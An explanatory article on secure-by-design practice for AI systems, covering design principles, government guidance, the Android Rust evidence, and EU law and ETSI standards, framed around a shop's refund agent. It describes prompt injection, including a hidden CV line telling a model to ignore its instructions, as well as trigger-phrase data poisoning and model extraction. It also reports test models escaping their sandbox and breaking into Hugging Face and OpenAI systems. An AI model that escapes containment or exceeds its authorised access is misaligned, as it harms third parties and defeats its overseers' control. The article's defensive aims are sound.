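# Secure-by-design AI systems and the open-source methods meant to deliver them

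## What "secure by design" means for an AI system

An AI system is secure by design when its makers treat protection against attack as a requirement from the first decision about what to build, and take responsibility for the result. The system includes the model, which is the trained program at its centre, and the data, code, tools, permissions and people around it. An attacker can get in through any of these. Microsoft engineers had defined the phrase "secure by design" for ordinary software by 2005, and in 2023 cyber security agencies from eighteen countries asked AI companies to work the same way.

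Much of the current worry is about agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools with limited human intervention. A shop's agent might read customers' email, look up their orders and issue refunds. Anyone can email it, and no employee reads most of the messages. US federal agencies have recently started writing "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. The definition of an SI agent in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) would also cover the shop's agent, because it takes in information and acts on its own toward a specified goal.

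### Built in, on by default, or added later

When a visitor types into a shop website's search box, a program turns the words into a database query. If the program pastes the words straight into the query, a visitor can type a fragment of database code and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the queries, and one vulnerable search box can expose the entire database. Security by design means removing this whole class of attack when designing the site. The maker can do this by using parameterised queries everywhere in the site. These send the query and the visitor's words to the database separately, so it never runs the words as code.

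"Secure by default" refers to a product's state when it reaches the customer. If every home router of one model ships with the same password, anyone who knows it can log in to any of them. A router that is secure by default comes with its own strong password or makes the owner set one during installation. The owner doesn't have to look for a safety setting or pay extra.

Suppose the website's maker skipped the parameterised queries and, after a break-in, added a filter that strips suspicious characters from the search box. The order form and the login page still build their queries the old way, so attackers move there. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies describe this pattern in 2023 guidance, reproduced in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*. They write that a manufacturer patches one flaw in how a product handles input, and somebody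 soon finds another path through the code that the patch does not cover. The agencies have a similar complaint about "hardening guides", the lists of settings that a customer must change to make a product safe. These guides are often hard to find, and many assume an expert reader. The agencies would rather products arrive locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing each setting.

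The agencies count secure by default as one form of secure by design. They concede that products built this way "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities", and their definition requires only that a product *reasonably* protect against attackers. So the label describes how a maker built the product and what it takes responsibility for, but doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail.

### Where the idea comes from

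Much of what "secure by design" means for an AI system is already in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by two MIT researchers, Saltzer and Schroeder. They saw that security is hard to engineer because the requirement is negative: the system must prevent every unauthorised action, including those nobody has thought of. They knew of no complete method for building a large system that does this, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Levchenko (2017) reprints the page listing them in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides. Three of the eight apply directly to the shop's agent.

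Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job needs. An agent that refunds orders, for example, has no access to payroll files. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas forgetting an entry in a list of prohibitions lets an intruder in, possibly without anyone noticing. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and staff may use only in an emergency.

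Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against current permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of programs that reuse the result of an earlier permission check to save time. If a shop suspends refunds on an account at noon, an agent relying on a check from that morning will still issue refunds in the afternoon.

According to Smith, the principle of least privilege became a staple of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity of design "failed to thrive".

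Microsoft turned this kind of advice into company procedure. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls a two-hour meeting in December 2001 in which he explained security flaws to Bill Gates and left him a copy of the book *Writing Secure Code*. In January 2002, Gates sent the whole company a memo that put trustworthy computing first. The Security Development Lifecycle followed, and it has been part of Microsoft's software development since 2004. According to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, its purpose was to catch security problems early instead of retrofitting protection at the end.

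Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the steps for developing secure software. When a team starts planning a product, it gets an adviser from a central security group. During design, it writes a threat model that describes what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how, and what will stop them. While writing code, the developers run scanning tools, review one another's work, and use "fuzzing", feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. A concentrated round of review and testing comes next. Before release, a team independent of the developers judges whether the software is ready for customers, and support continues after release. Lipner and Howard already distinguish secure by design, which means building software to resist attack, from secure by default, which assumes that flaws remain and therefore calls for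 running the software with few privileges and with rarely used features switched off.

They also admit that Microsoft's effort to stop adding security at the end of development began, in part, with a concentrated security review near the end, because Windows Server 2003 and several other products were already that far along when the company started.

Governments took up the phrase on 13 April 2023, when CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries issued CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023). After comments from hundreds of people, companies and trade associations, a larger group of agencies published the expanded October version that the Australian Cyber Security Centre carries. It has three principles:

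- Manufacturers take ownership of customers' security outcomes. What counts is what happens to customers, however much effort the company can point to. If a customer suffers a break-in because an optional safeguard was off, the manufacturer should consider making that safeguard standard, at no charge.
- Manufacturers practise "radical transparency and accountability". They publish threat models, full records of vulnerabilities, and a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a product.
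- Security gets leadership from the top. Executives decide whether a safer design is worth a later release date, so the agencies want a named executive in charge.

One objection to transparency is that it gives attackers useful information. The agencies reply that "overwhelming evidence" shows attackers succeed without that information, but they cite none of this evidence at that point.

Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that the principles were voluntary and that observers saw them as a first step towards making software companies liable for flaws. Three years later, uptake looks poor. In an August 2026 review, summarised by Zorz (2026) in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, CISA found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use belong to types that have ranked among the 25 worst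 nearly every year since 2019. These types include injection flaws, such as SQL injection. CISA blames company culture and slow adoption. That is plausible, but an industry-wide count of old flaws cannot show whether companies ignored the advice or the advice does not work. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the programme at CISA, have since left to continue it through a new venture, which DiMolfetta (2026) covered in November 2026 in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

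### The 2023 guidelines for AI

The October principles covered AI in a short passage. A month later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published a document devoted to it, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. CISA announced that 23 organisations had co-sealed the guidelines and that they apply to all types of AI system, not just the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

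The shop in the example may rent its model from one company, buy the agent software from another and add its own customer records, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for security. NCSC and CISA say that whoever provides an AI component should be responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain, since those users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and advise them how to use the component safely.

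The guidelines then follow a system through four stages.

1. *Secure design.* The provider first asks whether AI suits the task at all (a web form might handle most refunds). It writes a threat model, limits the actions that the AI can trigger, applies least privilege, and makes users opt in to riskier capabilities. It treats a model from outside as untrusted code, because merely loading the file can run a hidden program.
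2. *Secure development.* The provider checks its suppliers and keeps track of everything worth stealing or corrupting, which for AI includes models, training data, prompts and logs. It documents provenance, meaning where each model and dataset came from and how somebody made it.
3. *Secure deployment.* The provider guards the model and the machines it runs on, prepares for incidents, and releases the system only after security tests such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also publishes cryptographic hashes or signatures of the model's files, so that anyone can detect a later change. Doing this with signatures is known as model signing.
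4. *Secure operation and maintenance.* The provider watches what goes into the system and what comes out, delivers updates automatically, and shares what it learns with others.

Most of this is established software practice, with models and data added as things to protect, and NCSC and CISA present it as closely aligned with existing standards. One item under the fourth stage is more specific to AI. A change to the data, model or prompt can change how the system behaves, so the provider should treat a major change like a new version of the product. Even rewriting one sentence in the shop agent's standing instructions may change its behavior enough to count as a major change.

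The guidelines have a weakness as a standard for assessing systems. NCSC and CISA phrase each item as a description of a provider who already does the right thing, for example "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI." They repeatedly ask for "appropriate" controls without setting a threshold. This gives a conscientious team a useful agenda but is much less useful to an auditor deciding whether the shop's agent passes.

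They also say little about agents, beyond advising providers to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger. Six agencies later wrote separate advice on agents. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), says never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out the shop's agent, which handles personal data and pays out money.

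### What is different about AI

In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules that a colleague can read. A machine-learning model learns patterns from data instead. How the shop's model responds to an angry email depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and the refund policy isn't written out anywhere in them. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, but nobody can inspect weights that way. Testers mostly have to try inputs and watch what happens, so they learn only about the inputs they tried.

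A language model also receives all its input as a single run of text, including the shop's instructions and the customer's email. It processes this text as tokens, or pieces of words. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C, explains that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and the material it is meant to work on.

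Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material that the model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is *indirect* prompt injection, since the candidate never touches the system. A customer could try the same on the shop's agent with a line of white text at the foot of a complaint. David C thinks the resemblance to SQL injection misleads people. Parameterised queries work because a database handles code and data differently, which a language model does not. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the email as data or training the model to give priority to the shop's instructions, but David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever prevent them completely. If that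 is right, secure by design cannot mean the same thing for prompt injection as it does for the search box. The designers have to assume that someone will fool the model and decide in advance how much a fooled model can do. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the user feedback that developers later train on, so that the model acquires behaviour its makers did not intend. Suppose the shop retrains its agent each month on conversations that customers rated highly. A group of fraudsters could open accounts, use one odd phrase in every complaint, and give top marks whenever they receive a refund. After enough rounds of training, the phrase alone might trigger a refund. This behaviour is harder to trace than an injected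 instruction, which investigators can find in a message, because it is stored in the model's weights and remains after the messages that caused it are gone. NCSC and CISA tell providers to check and clean user feedback before training a model on it, because "training data defines system behaviour".

An attacker can steal a model directly, by breaking in and copying the weights, or indirectly, by sending it many questions and using the answers to build an imitation or reconstruct some of the training data. NCSC and CISA cite research from 2016 and 2020 on these query-based attacks. The loss is partly commercial, but theft also creates security risks. If the shop trained its model on old customer email, a stolen copy may reveal customers' details, and the thief can rehearse attacks on it in private until one works. The agencies recommend ordinary access controls for the weights, and controls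 on the query interface to detect and prevent extraction attempts.

### Four things people call "open"

Proposals for securing AI often use the word "open", which can refer to source code, a specification, the process of writing a specification, or a model's weights.

Open source code is code that anyone may read, run and change. One example is IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the testing tools that NCSC and CISA list. An open specification is a published description of how something should work, which anyone can follow. A product can follow one fully even if its own code is secret. The 2023 principles recommend OpenID Connect, an open specification for signing in to many services through a single account.

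Published security guidance differs in how much say outsiders had in the text. Microsoft developed its Security Development Lifecycle for its own use before making it available to developers everywhere. CISA and its partners invited comment on their principles and revised them in response, but the agencies controlled the drafting. In a fully open process, outsiders can take part in both the drafting and the decisions.

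An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its maker also releases the training data and code. People can run, test and alter the model without asking permission, but they cannot tell what it will do just by inspecting its parameters. Once the parameters are public, their theft is no longer a concern, but any attacker can practise on a copy of the model.

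The classic argument for openness is open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. Protection should depend on a key or password that its owner can keep secret, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. They noted that some people, especially those used to military security, agreed that a mechanism should survive exposure but would still hide it to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected.

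That argument suits code and specifications better than it suits weights, because a model's resistance to a malicious email does not depend on a key that the shop could keep secret. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets whatever weaknesses training left in them. An open-source methodology, meaning a way of working published for anyone to use and change, does not require open weights. A company can apply a public checklist and public testing tools to a model that it never releases.

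Industry coalitions, along with several foundations and governments, hold that shared open methods make AI deployment trustworthy. One such coalition is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which the standards body OASIS Open has hosted since July 2024. The claim is true only if the methods make real systems harder to attack and are open enough for people outside the company to confirm it.

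## Whether building security in early pays

Few AI systems have been in use long enough to show whether early security work was worth the effort. Ordinary software has a longer history, and one of the best records comes from Android, Google's phone operating system.

### Android's change of language

Google's engineers wrote much of Android in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory themselves. If a program reserves room for 100 characters and then stores 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those 20 carefully may be able to take over the program. Such mistakes are called memory-safety flaws. Rust, a newer language, gives programmers similar control over the machine, but it rejects some dangerous code before the program can run and halts the program if other code would reach outside its memory.

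Google aimed to shift new Android code to memory-safe languages over time rather than convert the existing C and C++, according to its *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). About 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust.

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android's security bulletins fell every year, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google figures summarised by the security company ThreatDown. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Because the number of these flaws also fell until at least 2022, growth in other kinds of flaw can't fully explain the falling share up to then.

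The numbers fell fast even though all the old code was still in place. This is probably because people have spent years finding and fixing flaws in old code, while new code still has all of its mistakes. Changing how programmers write new code therefore has a quick effect.

Vander Stoep also compares the rate of memory-safety flaws in each language. Google has found one such flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. Measurement alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but the exact ratio is less certain because it depends on a single flaw and people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. If researchers found another hundred flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be about a fiftieth of the C and C++ rate.

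Google caught the one flaw before public release, and another of Android's defences, which puts off-limits zones around some blocks of memory, would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Rust makes this kind of flaw far rarer but doesn't eliminate it, partly because about 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language normally forbids.

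The switch to Rust seems to have saved work as well. Vander Stoep compared code changes of similar size, made by groups of developers that overlapped considerably. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and among medium and large changes, the team withdrew Rust ones about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These measures don't include the effort of learning a new language. Vander Stoep suspects that growing experience with Rust explains a large improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024, so a company switching now might not see the benefit for some time.

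This evidence is Google's account of its own product, and there is no version of Android that stayed with C++ to compare it with. It is still stronger than most evidence on whether early security work is worthwhile. Google counted flaws over seven years, while many companies report only their efforts. It also announced the policy before most of the results came in, so the explanation was not chosen afterwards to fit them. The flaws that declined are the ones Rust prevents, for reasons any programmer can check.

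### The hundredfold claim

A more familiar argument for starting early is that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the beginning. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of this claim to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. Boehm used data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, when programmers still worked with punch cards. Even then, he had data suggesting that the cost rose less steeply for small projects.

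Later sources often add less evidence than they seem to. Menzies and colleagues examined a table of nine supposed studies of the effect in a 2004 report on NASA projects. Only one entry, Boehm's book, used data from real projects, and four were fictitious examples. They found other real evidence elsewhere, but it conflicts. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much on large projects, but didn't provide the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some non-critical flaws took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours to fix late.

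The team then tested the claim on 171 projects run between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, commercial websites and medical devices. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the stages at which each flaw entered the project and was removed. If the claim held for these projects, a mistake in the requirements (what the software must do) should have taken far longer to fix during system testing than during a requirements review.

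| Where the mistake entered | Median fix at first review | Median fix in system testing | Slowest tenth of fixes, first review | Slowest tenth of fixes, system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | 42 minutes or more | 126 minutes or more |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 37 minutes or more | 40 minutes or more |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 35 minutes or more | 47 minutes or more |

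The highest median fix time in the study was 33 minutes, for requirements mistakes found when developers first combined the parts of the program. The only statistically significant increase was for planning mistakes, where the time to fix one tripled from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 minutes in tests of individual program units.

Fix times varied so widely that the tests could easily have missed a modest increase, and most of the medians in the table do rise. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and two months, and all of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined way of working meant to catch problems early. Two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed it. Menzies and colleagues think the effect may still occur in very large systems, or where an early decision about the overall structure is too expensive to reverse.

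For security, the more serious limitation is that the data end before delivery and omit how severe each flaw was. Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the rules the shop's agent uses to approve refunds. Correcting it might take 15 minutes in testing and 15 minutes a year after launch, but by then the shop may have paid out thousands of fraudulent refunds. The hundredfold figure is a poor argument for secure design because it concerns the cost of repairs. A better argument is the damage attackers do before the repair, which the data from the 171 projects don't cover.

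### What the pledge produced

CISA tried to get much of the industry to change at once. In May 2024, CISA announced that 68 software manufacturers had signed a voluntary pledge based on its secure-by-design principles. The pledge covers business software and cloud services. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signatories promise a good-faith effort over the following year towards seven goals:

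- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for further proof of identity besides a password
- reduce the use of default passwords shared across a product
- reduce one or more entire classes of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without facing legal action
- publish accurate and timely records of vulnerabilities
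- give customers the logs they need to find out whether someone has broken in

Companies choose how to pursue each goal and how to demonstrate progress. CISA asks them to publicly document any measurable progress within a year, but it "does not enforce nor verify adherence". Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the programme, told Government Technology that CISA hoped public pressure would make companies keep their commitments.

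More companies have signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge than have reported their progress on it. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* at one point listed 267 names, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the number at 367 in July 2026. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, mostly with links to their own announcements. Others reported elsewhere, including Sophos, which according to Bright Defense said in July 2025 that it had made progress but had not fully met every goal.

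Some of the published changes are concrete. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Microsoft reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on high-priority security work for 11 months. That figure measures effort and provides little evidence of whether customers suffered fewer break-ins.

Even a complete set of reports could not show that the pledge worked. The companies volunteered, and many sell security products, so they may have been planning the same changes anyway. Each picks its own products and measures, and there is no matched group of non-signatories to compare them with. Counting published vulnerabilities would not show whether the pledge worked either, because CISA expects the count to rise at first as companies report more fully. A useful test would compare break-ins at customers of signatories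 with those at customers of similar non-signatories, before and after the pledge.

The programme has since lost much of its support in government. Its two leaders, Zabierek and Bob Lord, resigned in April 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's future was in doubt. TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reports that companies had been urging CISA to scale back the campaign. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, told CyberScoop that the agency's approach would evolve but that it remained committed to the principles. In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from major staff cuts, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026). The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix's *This cybersecurity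 agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (2026).

### Who pays for an insecure product

The usual economic explanation for why companies need persuading to design securely is that they don't pay for most of the damage insecure products cause. Suppose a company sells refund agents to a thousand shops. Another month of design work would cost it $300,000 and prevent an expected $2 million in fraud. If its contracts leave it liable for only a tenth of the losses, the work would save it $200,000, leaving it $100,000 worse off. It therefore releases the agent as it is, although the extra month would have left the company and its customers $1.7 million better off in total.

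Buyers might correct this by paying more for the safer product, if they could tell which one it was. But a shop comparing two refund agents finds that both websites promise strong security, so it chooses on price and features, which it can judge, and the more careful company has trouble recovering what it spent. The pledge was partly meant to give buyers something to examine. Bright Defense, which sells security reviews, suggests treating a signature as a reason to ask for evidence about the particular product, because signatories have no common audit format or scoring method.

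The size of these costs in practice is less clear. Government Technology reported that CISA had itself been asking for information on the costs of designing software securely and of not doing so.

The opposing view is that delaying a release also does harm. Customers go without a useful product, a competitor may take the market, and developers learn about some problems only once people use the software. The results of Menzies and colleagues give this view some support. If late repairs take little effort, it can be sensible to release a product with minor flaws and fix them as they appear. The same argument comes up in AI policy, where it concerns competition between countries. AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* recounts a claim that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, urged the president to drop a draft order because testing before release could set the United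 States back against China. The order the president signed on 2 June 2026 reduced the voluntary testing period for highly capable models to 30 days.

Developers can reasonably put speed ahead of security when they would bear the losses themselves, but this is harder to defend when the losses fall on other people who have not agreed to the risk. Android's experience also suggests that developers sometimes don't have to choose between the two, since adopting a safer programming language eventually made development faster.

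### Old precautions and new systems

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that AI companies have skipped precautions that the rest of the industry has known about for years. According to *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, November 2026), some of the world's largest technology companies failed to take basic precautions when testing advanced AI on systems connected to the internet. The tests led to break-ins at numerous outside websites, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research, and Australia's healthcare system. Because the companies monitored the tests poorly, they didn't detect most of the incidents until long afterwards.

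In *EFF to Lawmakers*, an earlier EFF article, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) write that better monitoring and stronger sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment) could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. They want new laws to close gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully. The models got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI had therefore isolated the models, but too weakly to contain them. EFF's claim that ordinary good practice would have been enough is plausible, though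 a stronger model might also have escaped a stronger sandbox. The incident still fits the economic argument well, because Hugging Face was harmed by another company's test.

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, so the lessons from ordinary software apply to it directly. The makers of the shop's refund tool, customer database and login page can rule out SQL injection or most memory-safety flaws by choosing the right methods at the start. The same is true of the sandbox around a model under test.

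Nobody can yet do this for the model itself. Rust's rules apply to every input a program might receive, including ones no tester thought of, but known training methods only make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Replacing the model also doesn't have the steady effect that replacing C++ does, because each new model has to be trained to resist prompt injection again and may fail in new places.

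## Choosing among open frameworks, formal standards and laws

A team building the shop's refund agent can choose from about a dozen published documents on AI security. These documents serve four purposes, as the agent's access to the refund tool illustrates.

- *Lists of threats* describe what can go wrong. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists "excessive agency", which includes letting a model do more than its task needs.
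- *Requirements* describe what the team has to achieve. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, an AI system gets only the permissions it needs to function.
- *Controls* are particular safeguards, usually numbered so that an auditor can work through them. The US standards agency NIST has one called AC-06, Least Privilege.
- *Legal duties* fall on particular companies, and a regulator can act against a company that ignores them.

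The team can't choose its legal duties, so it should check those first.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws make parts of secure design mandatory. Under the AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Each system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behavior. Where appropriate, safeguards must also address poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but an email containing injected instructions probably counts as an input designed to make the model err.

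The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and issuing refunds resembles none of them. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that a system meant only for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. If the shop later let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that might be credit scoring, and Article 15 could apply.

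The amending regulation also postponed Article 15, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system on the market by its date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a CV-sorting tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to meet Article 15. This exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities, but their providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

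The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU requested and published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

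Until a cybersecurity standard arrives, companies have little guidance on what "appropriate" means. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention measuring cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The duties in Article 55 fall on the company that makes the model, not on a business that rents it.

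The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, with or without AI. Manufacturers must deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and draw up a bill of materials. CISA and its partners asked for much the same in 2023, but only as voluntary principles.

Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. The duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours started earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Products sold before December 2027 are generally exempt from the rest of the Act unless someone substantially modifies them, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty applies to them too.

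In the example, the company that sells the agent software is the manufacturer, and the shop is its customer. (Software offered purely as an online service may fall outside the Act, so the shop should ask.)

The Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software separately because the foundation that looks after a free library usually sells nothing. The Act creates a new category for such organisations, the open-source software steward. A steward can be a foundation, a non-profit or a company, as long as it supports a project without directly commercialising it (Rybczynska, 2025, *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*).

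A steward's duties are fairly light. It must adopt and document a policy that encourages secure development and effective vulnerability handling, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). The Act exempts stewards from its fines. Their reporting duties began in September 2026, and their other duties begin in December 2027, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*.

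The law puts most of the responsibility on the company that sells the finished product, much as NCSC and CISA recommended for AI components in 2023. A company that builds the agent it sells on a free library has to check that the library is safe to use. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes that attest to the security of open-source software, which would make this check easier.

### ETSI's baseline standard

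For a system like the refund agent, EU law leaves most security decisions to the team. The most complete set of general requirements is ETSI EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025.

The ETSI standard derives from the 2023 guidelines by NCSC and CISA. The UK government used them to write a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, and took the code to ETSI. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification that April and later made it a European standard. Seven of the standard's 13 principles cite the 2023 guidelines, and its first four phases match the guidelines' four stages. ETSI added a fifth phase for retiring a system.

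| Phase | Principles | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as function and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | The team writes down why the shop needs an agent and which permissions it will have |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | The developer logs every change to the agent's standing instructions |
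| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | The shop tells customers how it uses and stores their email |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches<br>12. Monitor behaviour | The shop logs every refund the agent issues |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | The shop deletes the old agent's data and settings |

Most principles come with a statement of who is mainly responsible for them. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system. *System operators* deploy it in their own organisation, and *data custodians* control the data it uses. *End-users* are the employees and customers who use it. *Affected entities* are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly.

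One organisation can hold several of these roles. The shop is a system operator because it runs the agent, and a data custodian because it controls the customer records. If it adapts the agent itself, for example by retraining the model on old conversations, it also becomes a developer and takes on many more requirements. A small team that identifies its roles first can avoid working through provisions meant for its suppliers.

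In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the standard has to meet, and "should" marks a recommendation. Operators *shall* log system and user actions, but they only *should* analyse the logs. A shop that logged a month of fraudulent refunds and never looked at the log would still meet the logging requirement. Developers *shall* test a system before releasing it, but using independent testers and retesting after a major update are only recommendations. The shop's team would be wise to treat all three recommendations as requirements, because its agent handles money and may change often.

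One weakness of the ETSI standard for this agent is that it mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in its numbered provisions. The provisions' examples of attacks on AI are data poisoning and two methods of extracting information about training data, so a team that works only from them could overlook the agent's most obvious threat.

ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If David C of the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, nobody can meet that requirement literally. ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place. This is more realistic than the claim by the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, that organisations "can have full confidence" in secure AI systems because of this work (ETSI, 2026).

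### Turning one principle into three checks

Even a "shall" requirement can be too vague to check. Principle 7, on the supply chain, begins by requiring developers and operators to "follow secure software supply chain processes" but doesn't name any. The provisions after it are more specific, and the shop can turn them into checks by adding the missing details.

1. *Every poorly documented component has a written justification.* ETSI requires operators to justify using a model or component that is not well documented or secured, for example because no other supplier exists. They also need a risk assessment and safeguards, and they must share the documentation with users. ETSI doesn't define "well documented" here. The shop could decide that the supplier must at least state where the training data came from, what the model's known limits are, and how to verify its files. To check this, an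 auditor picks five components from the shop's inventory and asks for either the supplier's documents or the shop's justification.

2. *The shop has tested the exact model version it uses.* ETSI requires developers and operators to run evaluations again on released models that they intend to use, so a supplier's test results are not enough. The shop might send the agent 200 sample emails, 50 of them containing hidden instructions, and refuse to launch if any of them produces an unauthorised refund. The auditor compares the version number in the test record with the one now answering customers.

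3. *Users hear about a model update before it happens.* ETSI requires notice in an accessible form but sets no minimum period. The shop might choose seven days. The auditor compares the date of each notice with the date of the change.

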